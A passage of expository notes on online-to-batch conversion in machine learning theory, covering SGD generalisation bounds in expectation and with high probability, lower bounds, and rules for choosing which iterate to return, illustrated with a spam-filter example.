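The first relation is an equality, so this step does not loosen the bound. Dividing the right side by $n$ gives a bound on the excess population loss averaged over all $n$ iterates. But SGD should return a single parameter vector, and there are two simple ways to get one.

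One way to choose a single predictor from the SGD iterates is to draw an index $I$ uniformly from $1,\dots,n$, independently of the examples, and return $w_I$. Its expected population loss is exactly the average of the expected population losses of $w_1,\dots,w_n$. Because $I$ does not depend on the data, one can draw it first and stop the run when SGD reaches $w_I$.

The other option is to return the average $\bar w=\frac1n\sum_t w_t$. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values, so $F(\bar w)\le\frac1n\sum_tF(w_t)$. Orabona traces this averaging to a 1999 paper by Avrim Blum and others on the absolute loss.

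The theorem is therefore as follows. Suppose the examples are independent draws from one distribution, SGD uses each of them once, every loss $f(\cdot\,;z)$ is convex with gradients of length at most $G$, and $u$ is a fixed vector at distance $D$ from $w_1$. Then for $\widehat w=w_I$ and for $\widehat w=\bar w$,

$$\mathbb E\,F(\widehat w)\le F(u)+\frac{D^2}{2\eta n}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

With $\eta=D/(G\sqrt n)$ the excess is at most $DG/\sqrt n$.

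In the running example, $D=10$, and scaling each email vector to length at most 1 gives $G=1$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.1$, the expected excess population loss is at most 0.1. If some filter at distance 10 has population loss 0.05, SGD's output has an expected population loss of at most 0.15. The logistic loss on a misclassified email is at least $\ln2$, so the output misclassifies at most $0.15/\ln2$, or 22 percent, of new emails on average. Lowering the bound on the excess to 0.01 takes a million examples and a step size of 0.01.

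The expectation is over the draw of the training set and, for $w_I$, the draw of $I$. A particular run can do worse, and bounding the probability of that requires a separate argument.

### A proof that needs only gradients

Hazan and Kale (2014), in *Beyond the Regret Minimization Barrier*, prove the same bound by a slightly different route. They apply convexity to $F$ instead of to each loss. Since $g_t$ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $F$ at $w_t$,

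$$F(w_t)-F(u)\le\langle\nabla F(w_t),w_t-u\rangle=\mathbb E\left[\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}\right].$$

The regret proof already bounds the sum of the terms $\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle$ on every sequence, so the rest is the same.

This version holds even when some individual losses are not convex. Let $w$ lie in $[-1,1]$, and let the loss be $3w^2$ or $-w^2$ with equal probability. Half the examples have a concave loss, but the expected loss $F(w)=w^2$ is convex and the theorem applies with $G=6$.

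*Fast Minimization of Expected Logarithmic Loss via Stochastic Dual Averaging* (2023) states the conversion for an arbitrary online algorithm, provided each stochastic gradient is unbiased conditional on the past. Hazan describes the procedure as an online game with the linear losses $\langle g_t,w\rangle$. These losses depend on the learner's own choice $w_t$, so the conversion requires a regret bound that holds against an adaptive opponent, as the bound for online gradient descent does.

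### Where each assumption enters

The step $\mathbb E f(w_t;z_t)=\mathbb E F(w_t)$ uses both the independence of the samples and the single pass over them. On a second pass, $w_t$ already depends on $z_t$, so a low loss on $z_t$ partly reflects having trained on it, as when the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.644 in the three-word example. Because the samples are identically distributed, the same $F$ applies in every round. If the distribution drifts, the argument still bounds an average of losses, but each loss is taken under the distribution of its own round.

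The proof uses the assumption that $u$ is fixed in advance only to replace the comparator's average loss on the run by $F(u)$. Suppose instead that one picks a comparator $\widehat u$ after seeing all the data. Its average loss on the run is then its training loss $\widehat F(\widehat u)$. The regret bound holds for every comparator on every sequence, so for convex losses

$$\mathbb E\,F(\bar w)\le\mathbb E\left[\widehat F(\widehat u)+\frac{\|w_1-\widehat u\|^2}{2\eta n}\right]+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

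A vector that fits the training set well and lies close to the start thus guarantees a small population loss for SGD's output. The distance term prevents this from rewarding memorisation. Take $n$ training emails of length 1, no two of which share a word, with labels from coin flips. The filter $\widehat u=c\sum_i y_ix_i$ gives every training email a score of size $c$ with the correct sign, so its training loss is $\ln(1+e^{-c})$, which is as small as one likes for large $c$. But its distance from zero is $c\sqrt n$, and with the best step size the bound is

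$$\ln(1+e^{-c})+c=\ln(1+e^{c}).$$

This is never below $\ln2$, the loss of the filter with all weights zero.

The argument uses convexity twice, first in the regret bound and then in Jensen's inequality for the average. Returning a random iterate avoids the second use, which matters for models such as neural networks. For example, a model with parameters $a$ and $b$ that outputs $ab$ and is trained to output 1 under squared loss has zero loss at both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, but loss 1 at their average $(0,0)$. If the loss is convex only up to an error $\varepsilon$, averaging adds a second $\varepsilon$ to the one from the regret step. Hazan also suggests returning a random hypothesis when the learner chooses from a finite set, because averages may not exist there.

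The gradient bound $G$ enters only through the regret bound, in the term $\eta G^2/2$.

The theorem also applies only to the output of SGD, which Tewari and Chaudhuri (2015) give as a limitation of the method in *Generalization error bounds for learning to rank*. The theorem does not bound the gap between training and population loss for all parameter vectors at once, so it gives no guarantee for a vector found by minimising the training loss with another algorithm. Tewari and Chaudhuri also note that it does not extend to general non-convex Lipschitz losses.

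### Why the number of parameters does not appear

The proof uses parameter vectors only through distances and inner products, so it works the same way in any dimension. If the run starts at zero, adding a million words that never occur in any email to the spam filter's dictionary only appends zeros to each gradient and iterate, but it would worsen a bound that grows with the number of parameters.

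The bound can still depend on dimension through $D$ and $G$. A comparator with weights of $\pm1$ on $k$ words lies at distance $\sqrt k$ from zero. With $G=1$, a filter that needs 100 such weights has $D=10$. A filter that needs 10,000 has $D=100$ and requires 100 times as many examples for the same excess.

Tewari and Chaudhuri used the conversion to remove the number of documents per query from a ranking bound. Each example is a search query with $m$ documents, each described by a feature vector $x$ of length at most $R$, and the model sorts the documents by the score $\langle w,x\rangle$. An earlier bound, by Olivier Chapelle and Mingrui Wu, grew like $\sqrt m$, and benchmark datasets can have 100 to 1,000 documents per query. The gradient with respect to $w$ is a weighted sum of the $m$ document vectors, so if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $G_\phi$, the gradient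 has length at most $G_\phi R$. For the loss of ListNet, a standard ranking method, $G_\phi$ is at most 2 for every $m$. The conversion then gives an excess of order $G_\phi RD/\sqrt n$ for scoring vectors $w$ of length at most $D$.

Other online algorithms have bounds that depend on dimension. Exponential weights keeps a probability distribution over all parameter vectors and, after each example, multiplies the density at each vector by $e^{-\eta\cdot\text{loss}}$. For bounded convex losses, *A Generalization Bound for Online Variational Inference* (Chérief-Abdellatif, Alquier and Khan, 2019) converts the algorithm's regret into an excess population loss of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is often the number of parameters.

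For the logistic loss, the dimension-dependent bound can be much better or much worse. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, prove that exponential weights with a Gaussian starting distribution has a regret of at most

$$\frac d2\ln\left(1+\frac{B^2n}{4d}\right)+\frac12$$

against every $u$ of length at most $B$, when the inputs have length at most 1. With $B=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, online gradient descent started at zero has a regret bound of 1,000 in any dimension:

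| Parameters $d$ | Exponential weights | Per example | Gradient descent | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 1,009 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 50,000 | 44,800 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

For a dictionary of 50,000 words the exponential weights bound is useless, since the untrained filter has a loss of only 0.69 per email.

### The best possible rate

No learner can guarantee a rate better than order $DG/\sqrt n$ for all convex Lipschitz losses. *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (2025) credits the matching lower bound to Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin, whose book on the subject appeared in English in 1983. The bound can be proved using a one-parameter problem whose data are flips of a slightly biased coin.

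Let $w$ lie in $[-D,D]$, let each example be a coin flip $z=\pm1$, and let the loss be $-Gzw$. One side of the coin comes up with probability $\frac12(1+b)$, but the learner is not told which. If it is $+1$, the population loss is $F(w)=-Gbw$, which is smallest at $w=D$, so any $w\le0$ has excess population loss of at least $GbD$. If it is $-1$, the same bound holds for any $w\ge0$.

Now set $b=1/(2\sqrt n)$. For $n=10{,}000$ the favoured side comes up 50.25 percent of the time. It leads by 50 flips on average, but the lead has a standard deviation of 100, so the other side is ahead in about 31 percent of samples. When the two coins are equally likely, going with the majority is the best possible way to guess the favoured side. Every learner therefore ends on the wrong side, or at zero, at least 31 percent of the time for one of the coins, and its expected excess there is at least

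$$0.31\cdot GbD\approx0.15\,\frac{DG}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $D=10$ and $G=1$ this is 0.015, while the guarantee for SGD is 0.1. Only the constant can be improved. The argument assumes only that the learner has seen $n$ flips, so it also covers methods that pass over the data many times or minimise the training loss exactly.

### Where the route through regret loses something

The coin losses are linear. With curvature a learner can do better, and then the regret argument no longer gives the best rate.

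For $\alpha$-strongly convex losses, dividing the logarithmic regret bound by $n$ gives an excess of at most $\frac{G^2}{2\alpha n}(1+\ln n)$. Hazan and Kale proved that a batch learner, which returns only one vector at the end, can reach $\frac{G^2}{\alpha n}$. They also proved that for every online learner there is a distribution of strongly convex losses on which its expected regret is of order $\frac{G^2\ln n}{\alpha}$, so the logarithm in the regret bound cannot be removed. In the 2011 conference version they add that this holds even if the learner sees each loss function in full.

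Estimating the mean of a fair coin with values 0 and 1 shows where the logarithm comes from. Take the loss $\frac12(w-z)^2$, which has $\alpha=1$, and start at $w_1=0$. With step sizes $1/t$, online gradient descent computes the running mean of the flips, and its expected excess population loss after $t$ flips is $\frac1{8t}$. Regret adds up these errors over all rounds, including the large early ones, and $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1n$ is about $\ln n$. The final estimate has only the last and smallest error, $\frac1{8n}$.

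For 10,000 flips, a random iterate has an expected excess of about 0.000135, eleven times that of the final mean. The plain average of the iterates has an excess only about twice that of the final mean in this example, much smaller than its regret bound guarantees. Hazan and Kale's conclusion that any online-to-batch conversion is inherently suboptimal for strongly convex losses is true of the guarantee obtained by dividing regret by $n$, but an online algorithm's output can be better than that guarantee.

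Their own batch algorithm in fact uses the conversion theorem repeatedly. It runs SGD in epochs, starts each epoch from the average of the previous one, and then doubles the number of steps and halves the step size. The first epoch has 4 steps of size $1/\alpha$, so the product of the length $T_k$ and the step size $\eta_k$ is always $4/\alpha$. Let $\Delta_k$ be the expected excess at the start of epoch $k$. Strong convexity limits the squared distance to the minimiser to at most $2/\alpha$ times the excess, so the theorem gives

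$$\Delta_{k+1}\le\frac{\Delta_k}{\alpha\eta_kT_k}+\frac{\eta_kG^2}{2}=\frac{\Delta_k}4+\frac{G^2}{2^k\alpha}.$$

If $\Delta_k\le4G^2/(2^k\alpha)$, the two terms on the right are each at most $G^2/(2^k\alpha)$, and the bound on the excess halves. The starting excess is at most $2G^2/\alpha$, which satisfies the condition for $k=1$. Halving this bound each time the epoch length doubles gives the $1/n$ rate, and Hazan and Kale's final bound is $\frac{16G^2}{\alpha n}$.

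The factor $\frac12(1+\ln n)$ from the plain conversion exceeds 16 only beyond about 30 trillion examples, so for any realistic sample the bound with the logarithm is smaller. But the constants in these bounds may not reflect actual performance. Hazan and Kale report that in experiments by Alexander Rakhlin and others, their algorithm did better than SGD with plain averaging.

Logistic regression has a similar gap. Di Gennaro and colleagues' regret bound grows like $d\ln(Bn)$. Because the loss $-\ln p$ is convex in the predicted probability $p$, averaging the probabilities that exponential weights predicts over the rounds gives an excess loss of order $d\ln(Bn)/n$. A batch method by Jaouad Mourtada and Stéphane Gaïffas (2022), which combines two logistic regressions for each prediction, reaches order $d/n$, so the $\ln n$ comes from the conversion. But the batch bound grows polynomially with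 $B$, while the online one grows only logarithmically. Di Gennaro and colleagues leave open whether a batch method can have the best dependence on both $n$ and $B$.

SGD itself does not achieve logarithmic regret here. When $B$ is at least of order $\ln n$, any method that predicts with a single parameter vector of length at most $B$ can have regret of order $\sqrt n$ in the worst case. Exponential weights avoids this lower bound because it averages the logistic predictions of many parameter vectors, and that average need not match the prediction of any single vector.

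The gap can also be a power of $n$. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (2026) studies estimating a function of $d$ variables with smoothness $s$ from noisy values. If $s<d/2$, the best possible regret divided by $n$ is of order $n^{-s/d}$, while a batch learner can reach $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. For $d=4$ and $s=1$ these are $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the regret bound on the error takes 16 times as many examples, while halving the best batch learner's error takes 8 times as many.

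## Guarantees that hold with high probability

The theorem for one-pass SGD bounds the population loss averaged over possible training sets, but someone who trains a spam filter has one training set and one run. In the running example, with $D=10$, $G=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and a comparator whose population loss is 0.05, the expected population loss is at most 0.15. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$, so up to 22 percent of runs could still end with a loss of 0.69 or more, which is no better than the untrained filter. For a bound obtained this way to cover 99 percent of runs, it has to rise to 15.

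### The martingale along a run

Much better bounds come from comparing the population loss with the observed loss on the same run. Let

$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nF(w_t),\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nf(w_t;z_t).$$

The learner can compute $M$ by recording the loss on each example before updating on it, but cannot compute $\mu$. The difference $\mu-M$ is the average of the terms $X_t=F(w_t)-f(w_t;z_t)$. Given $z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}$, the vector $w_t$ is fixed and $z_t$ is a fresh sample, so $X_t$ has conditional mean zero. The running totals $S_t=X_1+\dots+X_t$ therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value.

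The $X_t$ are not independent, because the earlier examples determine $w_t$ and therefore how much the loss on $z_t$ can vary. *Online to batch conversion* (Zhang, 2019) compares this to a gambler who bets on fair coin flips and sets each stake after looking at the earlier flips. Given those earlier flips, the expected gain on the next one is still zero, so the gambler's winnings are a martingale.

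Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale can drift when each step is at most 1 in size, as it is for losses in $[0,1]$. The proof bounds the mean of $e^{\lambda S_n}$ for some $\lambda>0$. Between $-1$ and $1$, the convex function $e^{\lambda x}$ lies below its chord:

$$e^{\lambda x}\le\frac{1+x}2e^{\lambda}+\frac{1-x}2e^{-\lambda}.$$

Put $X_t$ in place of $x$ and take the expectation given the past. The terms in $X_t$ vanish, which leaves $\frac12(e^\lambda+e^{-\lambda})$, and this is at most $e^{\lambda^2/2}$. Applying the same step round by round, from the last back to the first, gives $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda S_n}\le e^{n\lambda^2/2}$. Markov's inequality then gives $P(S_n\ge s)\le e^{n\lambda^2/2-\lambda s}$, and the best choice $\lambda=s/n$ turns the right side into $e^{-s^2/(2n)}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ yields, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

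$$\mu\le M+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}n}.$$

This is Lemma 1 in the conference version of the paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. For $n=10{,}000$, the added term is 0.030 when $\delta=0.01$ and 0.053 when $\delta=10^{-6}$. Making the failure probability 10,000 times smaller therefore less than doubles the term, while with Markov's inequality it would multiply the whole bound by 10,000. The constant can be improved because, given the past, $X_t$ lies in an interval of length 1 rather than 2. This halves the term, to 0.015 for $\delta=0.01$.

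The argument uses neither convexity nor gradients, so it covers any online algorithm and any bounded loss, including a count of mistakes. Suppose a filter labels each of 10,000 emails before training on it and gets 400 wrong. Then, with 99 percent confidence, the filters produced during the run have a mean error rate of at most 7 percent on new emails. This bound requires no separate test set.

The inequality allows $\mu$ to vary between runs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider it unlikely that $\mu$ is nearly the same in every run without strong assumptions on the algorithm. For example, a learner that stops learning if the first email is spam has a small $\mu$ in some runs and a large one in others, and $M$ is small or large in the same runs. A regret bound rules out such learners because it keeps $M$ close to the comparator's loss on every sequence.

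### The comparator's own sampling error

The regret bound limits $M$ by the comparator's average loss on the same examples, $\frac1n\sum_tf(u;z_t)$. In expectation this average is $F(u)$. In a single run it may be higher, since an unlucky sample can contain many emails that are hard even for a good filter. The comparator therefore needs a concentration step of its own. Because $u$ is fixed in advance, the losses $f(u;z_t)$ are independent, and Azuma's inequality applies to them as well. Allowing each step to fail with probability $\delta/2$ keeps the total failure probability below $\delta$. With $R_n$ for the regret bound against $u$, losses in $[0,1]$ satisfy

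$$\mu\le F(u)+\frac{R_n}n+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$ the last term is 0.065.

Orabona chooses $u$ to minimise $F(u)+R_n(u)/n$. This vector is unknown, but it depends only on the distribution, not the sample, so the argument allows it. For a vector $\widehat u$ chosen after seeing the data, the training loss $\widehat F(\widehat u)$ replaces $F(u)$, as in the bound in expectation, and the proof needs only the learner's concentration step.

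Logistic loss is unbounded on the whole space, but in the running example SGD can project onto the ball of radius 10 around zero, where the loss on an email of length at most 1 never exceeds about 10. Both concentration terms then grow tenfold, to 0.65 in total, and the guarantee is $0.05+0.1+0.65=0.80$, worse than the untrained filter's loss of 0.69. With a million emails, the excess over 0.05 falls from 0.75 to 0.075.

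*Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) applies Azuma's inequality to gradients instead of losses. The quantity $\langle\nabla F(w_t)-g_t,\,w_t-u\rangle$ has conditional mean zero, and its absolute value is at most $2GB$ on a set of diameter $B$. This approach takes one concentration step instead of two and works even if only noisy gradients are available. In the running example, though, the added term is $2GB\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}\approx1.2$, which is larger than before.

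### Smaller terms when the losses are small

Azuma's inequality treats every step as if it could be as large as the range of the loss allows. But a filter with population loss 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 10 has a small loss on most emails. An inequality by David Freedman from 1975, which extends Bernstein's inequality from independent variables to martingales, uses the variances instead. Let $V_t$ be the variance of $X_t$ given the past, and suppose $X_t\le b$. For $x\le1$,

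$$e^x\le1+x+(e-2)x^2,$$

so for $\lambda\le1/b$ the conditional mean of $e^{\lambda X_t}$ is at most $e^{(e-2)\lambda^2V_t}$. The rest of the proof goes as before and gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^nX_t\le(e-2)\,\lambda\sum_{t=1}^nV_t+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}\lambda.$$

For losses in $[0,b]$, a small mean forces a small variance, because $V_t\le\mathbb E[f(w_t;z_t)^2\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}]\le b\,F(w_t)$. Hence

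$$\mu\le M+(e-2)\,\lambda b\,\mu+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

The unknown $\mu$ now appears on both sides, and solving for it weakens the bound by only a constant factor if $\lambda b$ is small. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) uses Freedman's inequality this way for both the learner and the demonstrator whose answers it learns from, with a free parameter in place of $\lambda$.

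In the running example, Bernstein's inequality cuts the comparator's term from 0.33 to 0.025, because the variance of the comparator's loss is at most $10\cdot0.05=0.5$. The observed loss $M$ is then at most $0.05+0.025+0.1=0.175$. With $\lambda=0.02$, chosen before the run, the last inequality gives $\mu\le0.24$. So with 10,000 emails, the bound that holds for 99 percent of runs drops from a useless 0.80 to 0.24, not far above the 0.15 that holds in expectation.

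Choosing $\lambda$ well in advance requires a guess at the loss. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*, avoid the guess by splitting the possible values of $\sum_tV_t$ into layers and giving each layer a share of the failure probability. For losses in $[0,1]$ they prove

$$\mu\le M+2\sqrt{\frac Mn\ln\frac{nM+3}\delta}+\frac{36}n\ln\frac{nM+3}\delta.$$

If the total observed loss $nM$ stays bounded as $n$ grows, the added terms shrink like $1/n$. But the constant 36 matters for moderate samples. These are the amounts that each inequality adds to $M$ at $\delta=0.01$:

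| Observed loss $M$ | $n=10{,}000$, Azuma | $n=10{,}000$, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile | $n=1{,}000{,}000$, Azuma | $n=1{,}000{,}000$, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.0030 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.0030 | 0.0031 |

The perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes on any sequence of email vectors of length at most 1 that some unit vector separates with margin 0.1, however long the sequence. After a million emails, this bound shows with 99 percent confidence that the mean error rate of the perceptron's iterates is at most 0.0005, whereas Azuma's inequality gives 0.0031.

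*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) avoids a separate fluctuation step by directly bounding the mean of the exponential of the learner's total excess. In that setting, Azuma's inequality would add a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ per example, while the direct method adds $3\ln(1/\delta)$ to the total, or 0.0014 per example at $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$.

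### Strongly convex losses

Strongly convex losses allow a regret of order $\ln n$, so the expected excess risk is of order $\ln n/n$. Applying Azuma's inequality twice would add terms of order $1/\sqrt n$ and lose this faster rate. Bernstein's inequality alone does not help if the best achievable loss is well above zero, as when estimating the mean of a fair coin.

Kakade and Tewari, in *On the Generalization Ability of Online Strongly Convex Programming Algorithms*, solved this by handling the learner and the comparator together. Let $u$ be the minimiser of $F$ on $W$, and consider

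$$\xi_t=F(w_t)-F(u)-\big(f(w_t;z_t)-f(u;z_t)\big).$$

A hard example raises both losses, and most of the increase cancels in the difference. Since the loss is $G$-Lipschitz, the variance of $\xi_t$ is at most $G^2\|w_t-u\|^2$. Strong convexity bounds the squared distance by a multiple of the excess, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\xi_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\le\frac{4G^2}\alpha\big(F(w_t)-F(u)\big).$$

The noise therefore dies out as the iterates approach the minimiser. Freedman's inequality gives a quadratic inequality in the total excess, and its solution is, for losses in $[0,b]$ and with probability at least $1-4\delta\ln n$,

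$$\mu-F(u)\le\frac{R_n}n+\frac{4G}n\sqrt{\frac{R_n\ln(1/\delta)}\alpha}+\max\left(\frac{16G^2}\alpha,\,6b\right)\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n.$$

The coin with loss $\frac12(w-z)^2$ and $w$ in $[0,1]$ has $\alpha=G=1$ and $b=\frac12$. With 10,000 flips and a total failure probability of 0.01, the three terms are 0.0005, 0.0026 and 0.0131, which add up to 0.016. Two Azuma steps give 0.033. With a million flips, the three-term total is 0.00018 and the Azuma bound is 0.0033. Kakade and Tewari stress that the correction is of lower order than the regret. This is true as $n$ grows, but in this example the last term is 26 times the regret term at 10,000 flips and still far larger at any realistic sample size.

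They also applied the theorem to PEGASOS, an SGD method for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss plus a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex. PEGASOS draws repeatedly from a stored training set, so $F$ here is the penalised training loss, and the theorem bounds the optimisation error with high probability, not the error on new data.

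*Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) extends the conversion to losses for which $e^{-af}$ is concave for some $a>0$, such as the logistic loss on a bounded set. If an algorithm has logarithmic regret on every sequence, the average of its iterates has excess risk of order $\ln n/n$ with high probability. A regret bound that holds only in expectation over the algorithm's randomness is not enough for this result.

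Exponential weights can lose the fast rate when it predicts with a mixture of many parameter vectors. Such a mixture can beat every single vector, so its excess loss can be negative, and good runs can then offset bad ones in the expectation. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) credits Jean-Yves Audibert with showing in 2007 that high-probability bounds for this method can fall back to order $1/\sqrt n$. The paper keeps a negative term in the regret bound and uses it to cancel the variance term from Freedman's inequality. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) instead runs the online algorithm on shifted losses and returns the ordinary average of its predictors.

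### Mean loss, averaged parameters and a random iterate

All these inequalities bound $\mu$, the mean population loss over the iterates. There may be no single parameter vector with this loss, and the guarantee for the vector that SGD returns depends on how one chooses it.

If $F$ is convex, the averaged parameters $\bar w$ satisfy $F(\bar w)\le\mu$ in every run, by Jensen's inequality. The bound on $\mu$ therefore also holds for $F(\bar w)$ with the same probability. In the running example, the loss of $\bar w$ is at most 0.24 in at least 99 percent of runs. If $F$ is not convex, $F(\bar w)$ may be much larger than $\mu$, as with the model that outputs $ab$.

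Using a randomly drawn iterate $w_I$ does not require convexity, but $\mu$ is only its expected loss over the draw of $I$. For a single draw, we have only Markov's inequality, under which the drawn filter could be no better than the untrained one with probability up to 34 percent, even in a run with $\mu\le0.24$.

This is close to what can happen. In the earlier example, every loss is $|w-10|$, and the learner, moving from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, has a total loss of 505. There is no sampling noise. Over 10,000 rounds, $\mu=505/10{,}000\approx0.05$, and the averaged parameter also has a loss of about 0.05. But 51 of the iterates have a loss of 5 or more, so a random draw picks one of them with probability 0.51 percent, compared with the upper bound of 1.01 percent from Markov's inequality.

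Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile apply their bound to a random draw when the loss is not convex, and it again limits only the mean over the draw. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) states its result in this mixed form, with high probability over the run and in expectation over the drawn iterate. A filter that draws a new index for every incoming email avoids the problem, since its error rate over many emails is the mean error rate of the iterates. However, it must store all $n$ iterates.

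## Choosing which iterate to return

A run of one-pass SGD leaves $n$ parameter vectors, and a spam filter needs one. A random iterate needs no convexity, but a single draw can turn out much worse than $\mu$, the mean population loss over the iterates. The average of the parameters stays at or below $\mu$ in every run if $F$ is convex, and it needs memory for one extra vector, which SGD updates as it goes:

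$$\bar w_t=\left(1-\frac1t\right)\bar w_{t-1}+\frac1t\,w_t.$$

Both rules give the first iterate as much weight as the last. This is why both have an expected loss of 0.05 in the earlier example with loss $|w-10|$, even though every iterate after the hundredth has zero loss. To do better, one can test the iterates, or assume the later ones are better and favor them.

### Testing the iterates

The simplest method, which doesn't require convexity, is to test a few randomly drawn iterates on held-out data. By Markov's inequality, at least half of the iterates have a population loss of at most $2\mu$, so ten random draws include at least one such iterate with probability 99.9 percent. For losses in $[0,1]$, testing all ten on 2,000 fresh examples estimates their population losses to within 0.044 with 99 percent confidence. The iterate with the lowest test loss then has a population loss within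 0.087 of the lowest among the ten.

Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tight Analyses for Non-Smooth Stochastic Gradient Descent* that picking the best of several runs can require far more data for testing than for training. SGD can reach an error of order $1/T$ on a strongly convex problem with $T$ examples, but estimating a loss to that accuracy takes on the order of $T^2$ examples, or 100 million for $T=10{,}000$. For general convex losses, the target accuracy is only $1/\sqrt T$, so testing takes about as many examples as training.

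Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in their 2004 paper, set no data aside. They test each $w_t$ on the examples that SGD had not yet used when it produced $w_t$. Late iterates have few such examples, so the rule adds a penalty for a short test and returns the iterate with the smallest penalised loss. One penalty that works for losses in $[0,1]$ is

$$c_t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2(n-t+1)}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every test average lies within $c_t$ of $F(w_t)$, so the chosen $\widehat w$ satisfies $F(\widehat w)\le F(w_t)+2c_t$ for every $t$. Averaging over $t$ gives

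$$F(\widehat w)\le\mu+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}n}.$$

At $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$ the added term is 0.11. The rule returns one vector without convexity, but it takes about 50 million loss evaluations.

### A rule that is never worse than a random draw

Picking the candidate with the lowest test loss can be worse than picking one at random. Suppose filter A has a loss of 0.5 on every email, while filter B has a loss of 0.4 on 70 percent of emails and 1 on the rest, so its population loss is 0.58. If each filter is tested on one email, B has the lower loss 70 percent of the time. Choosing the filter with the lower test loss therefore gives an expected population loss of 0.556, compared with 0.54 for choosing by coin toss.

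Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, found a rule that uses the tests and never does worse than a uniform draw. Given one test loss $\ell_i$ in $[0,1]$ per candidate, it keeps each candidate $i$ independently with probability $1-\ell_i$, then draws uniformly from those it kept, or from all candidates if it kept none. Its expected loss is lower than a uniform draw's by at least the variance of the candidates' population losses. On the two filters, its expected loss is 0.537. The paper also proves that no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some.

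The guarantee requires independent test losses. The probability that the rule picks candidate $i$ is linear in each test loss separately, so independence makes its expected value equal to the probability computed from the population losses. With the population losses as input, the rule is more likely to pick better candidates.

Iterates of one run depend on each other, but Bhaskara and colleagues get independent tests by splitting the run. They test each $w_i$ from the first half on one example from the second half, $z_{i+n/2}$, which SGD also trains on later. With probability one half they return the iterate that the rule chooses from the first half, and otherwise they return one drawn uniformly from the second half. In the example with loss $|w-10|$, after scaling the losses to $[0,1]$, this cuts the expected loss of the returned parameter from 0.05 to about 0.017.

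Choosing by the losses that SGD records during training would be more convenient, but it does not work. Suppose the first of two filters classifies 80 percent of emails correctly. If it classifies its test email correctly, the second filter is equally good. If not, the update overcorrects and the second filter classifies only 40 percent correctly. A rule that picks the filter with the better test result, and tosses a coin on a tie, then picks the worse filter whenever the first fails its test and the second passes. Its expected error rate is 25.6 percent, against 24 percent for a coin toss. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that every other rule also does worse than a coin toss in some case like this.

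The rule can be extended to any fixed weights in place of uniform ones, such as weights that favour late iterates. But no rule can always do at least as well as two different sets of fixed weights at once, even with only two candidates, so the user has to choose in advance which weights to compare against.

### Averaging the later iterates

Strongly convex losses give a reason to favour late iterates. Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011), in *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization*, showed that if the loss has kinks, the average of all iterates can have an error of order $\ln T/T$, so a better proof cannot remove the logarithm. Averaging only the last half of the iterates, the standard choice, restores the best rate of $1/T$ with no other change to the algorithm.

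Such a suffix average has a practical drawback. Without storing every iterate, one must know $T$ to know when to start averaging. Shamir and Zhang (2012), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization*, proposed a running average that avoids this:

$$\bar w_t=\left(1-\frac{\gamma+1}{t+\gamma}\right)\bar w_{t-1}+\frac{\gamma+1}{t+\gamma}\,w_t.$$

With $\gamma=0$, this is the plain average. For larger $\gamma$, an iterate's weight grows roughly like $t^\gamma$, so with $\gamma=3$ the last half of the run gets about 94 percent of the weight. The rule achieves the optimal rate, up to constants, for both convex and strongly convex losses. In their experiments with support vector machines on three datasets, it did best or nearly best, performing about as well as averaging the last half and clearly better than the plain average.

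### Why regret says nothing about the last iterate

In practice most people return the last iterate, but low regret doesn't guarantee that this iterate has low loss. Regret is a sum, and a sum can be small even when its final term is large. For example, a learner with zero loss in the first 9,999 rounds and a loss of 1 in the last has an average loss of only 0.0001.

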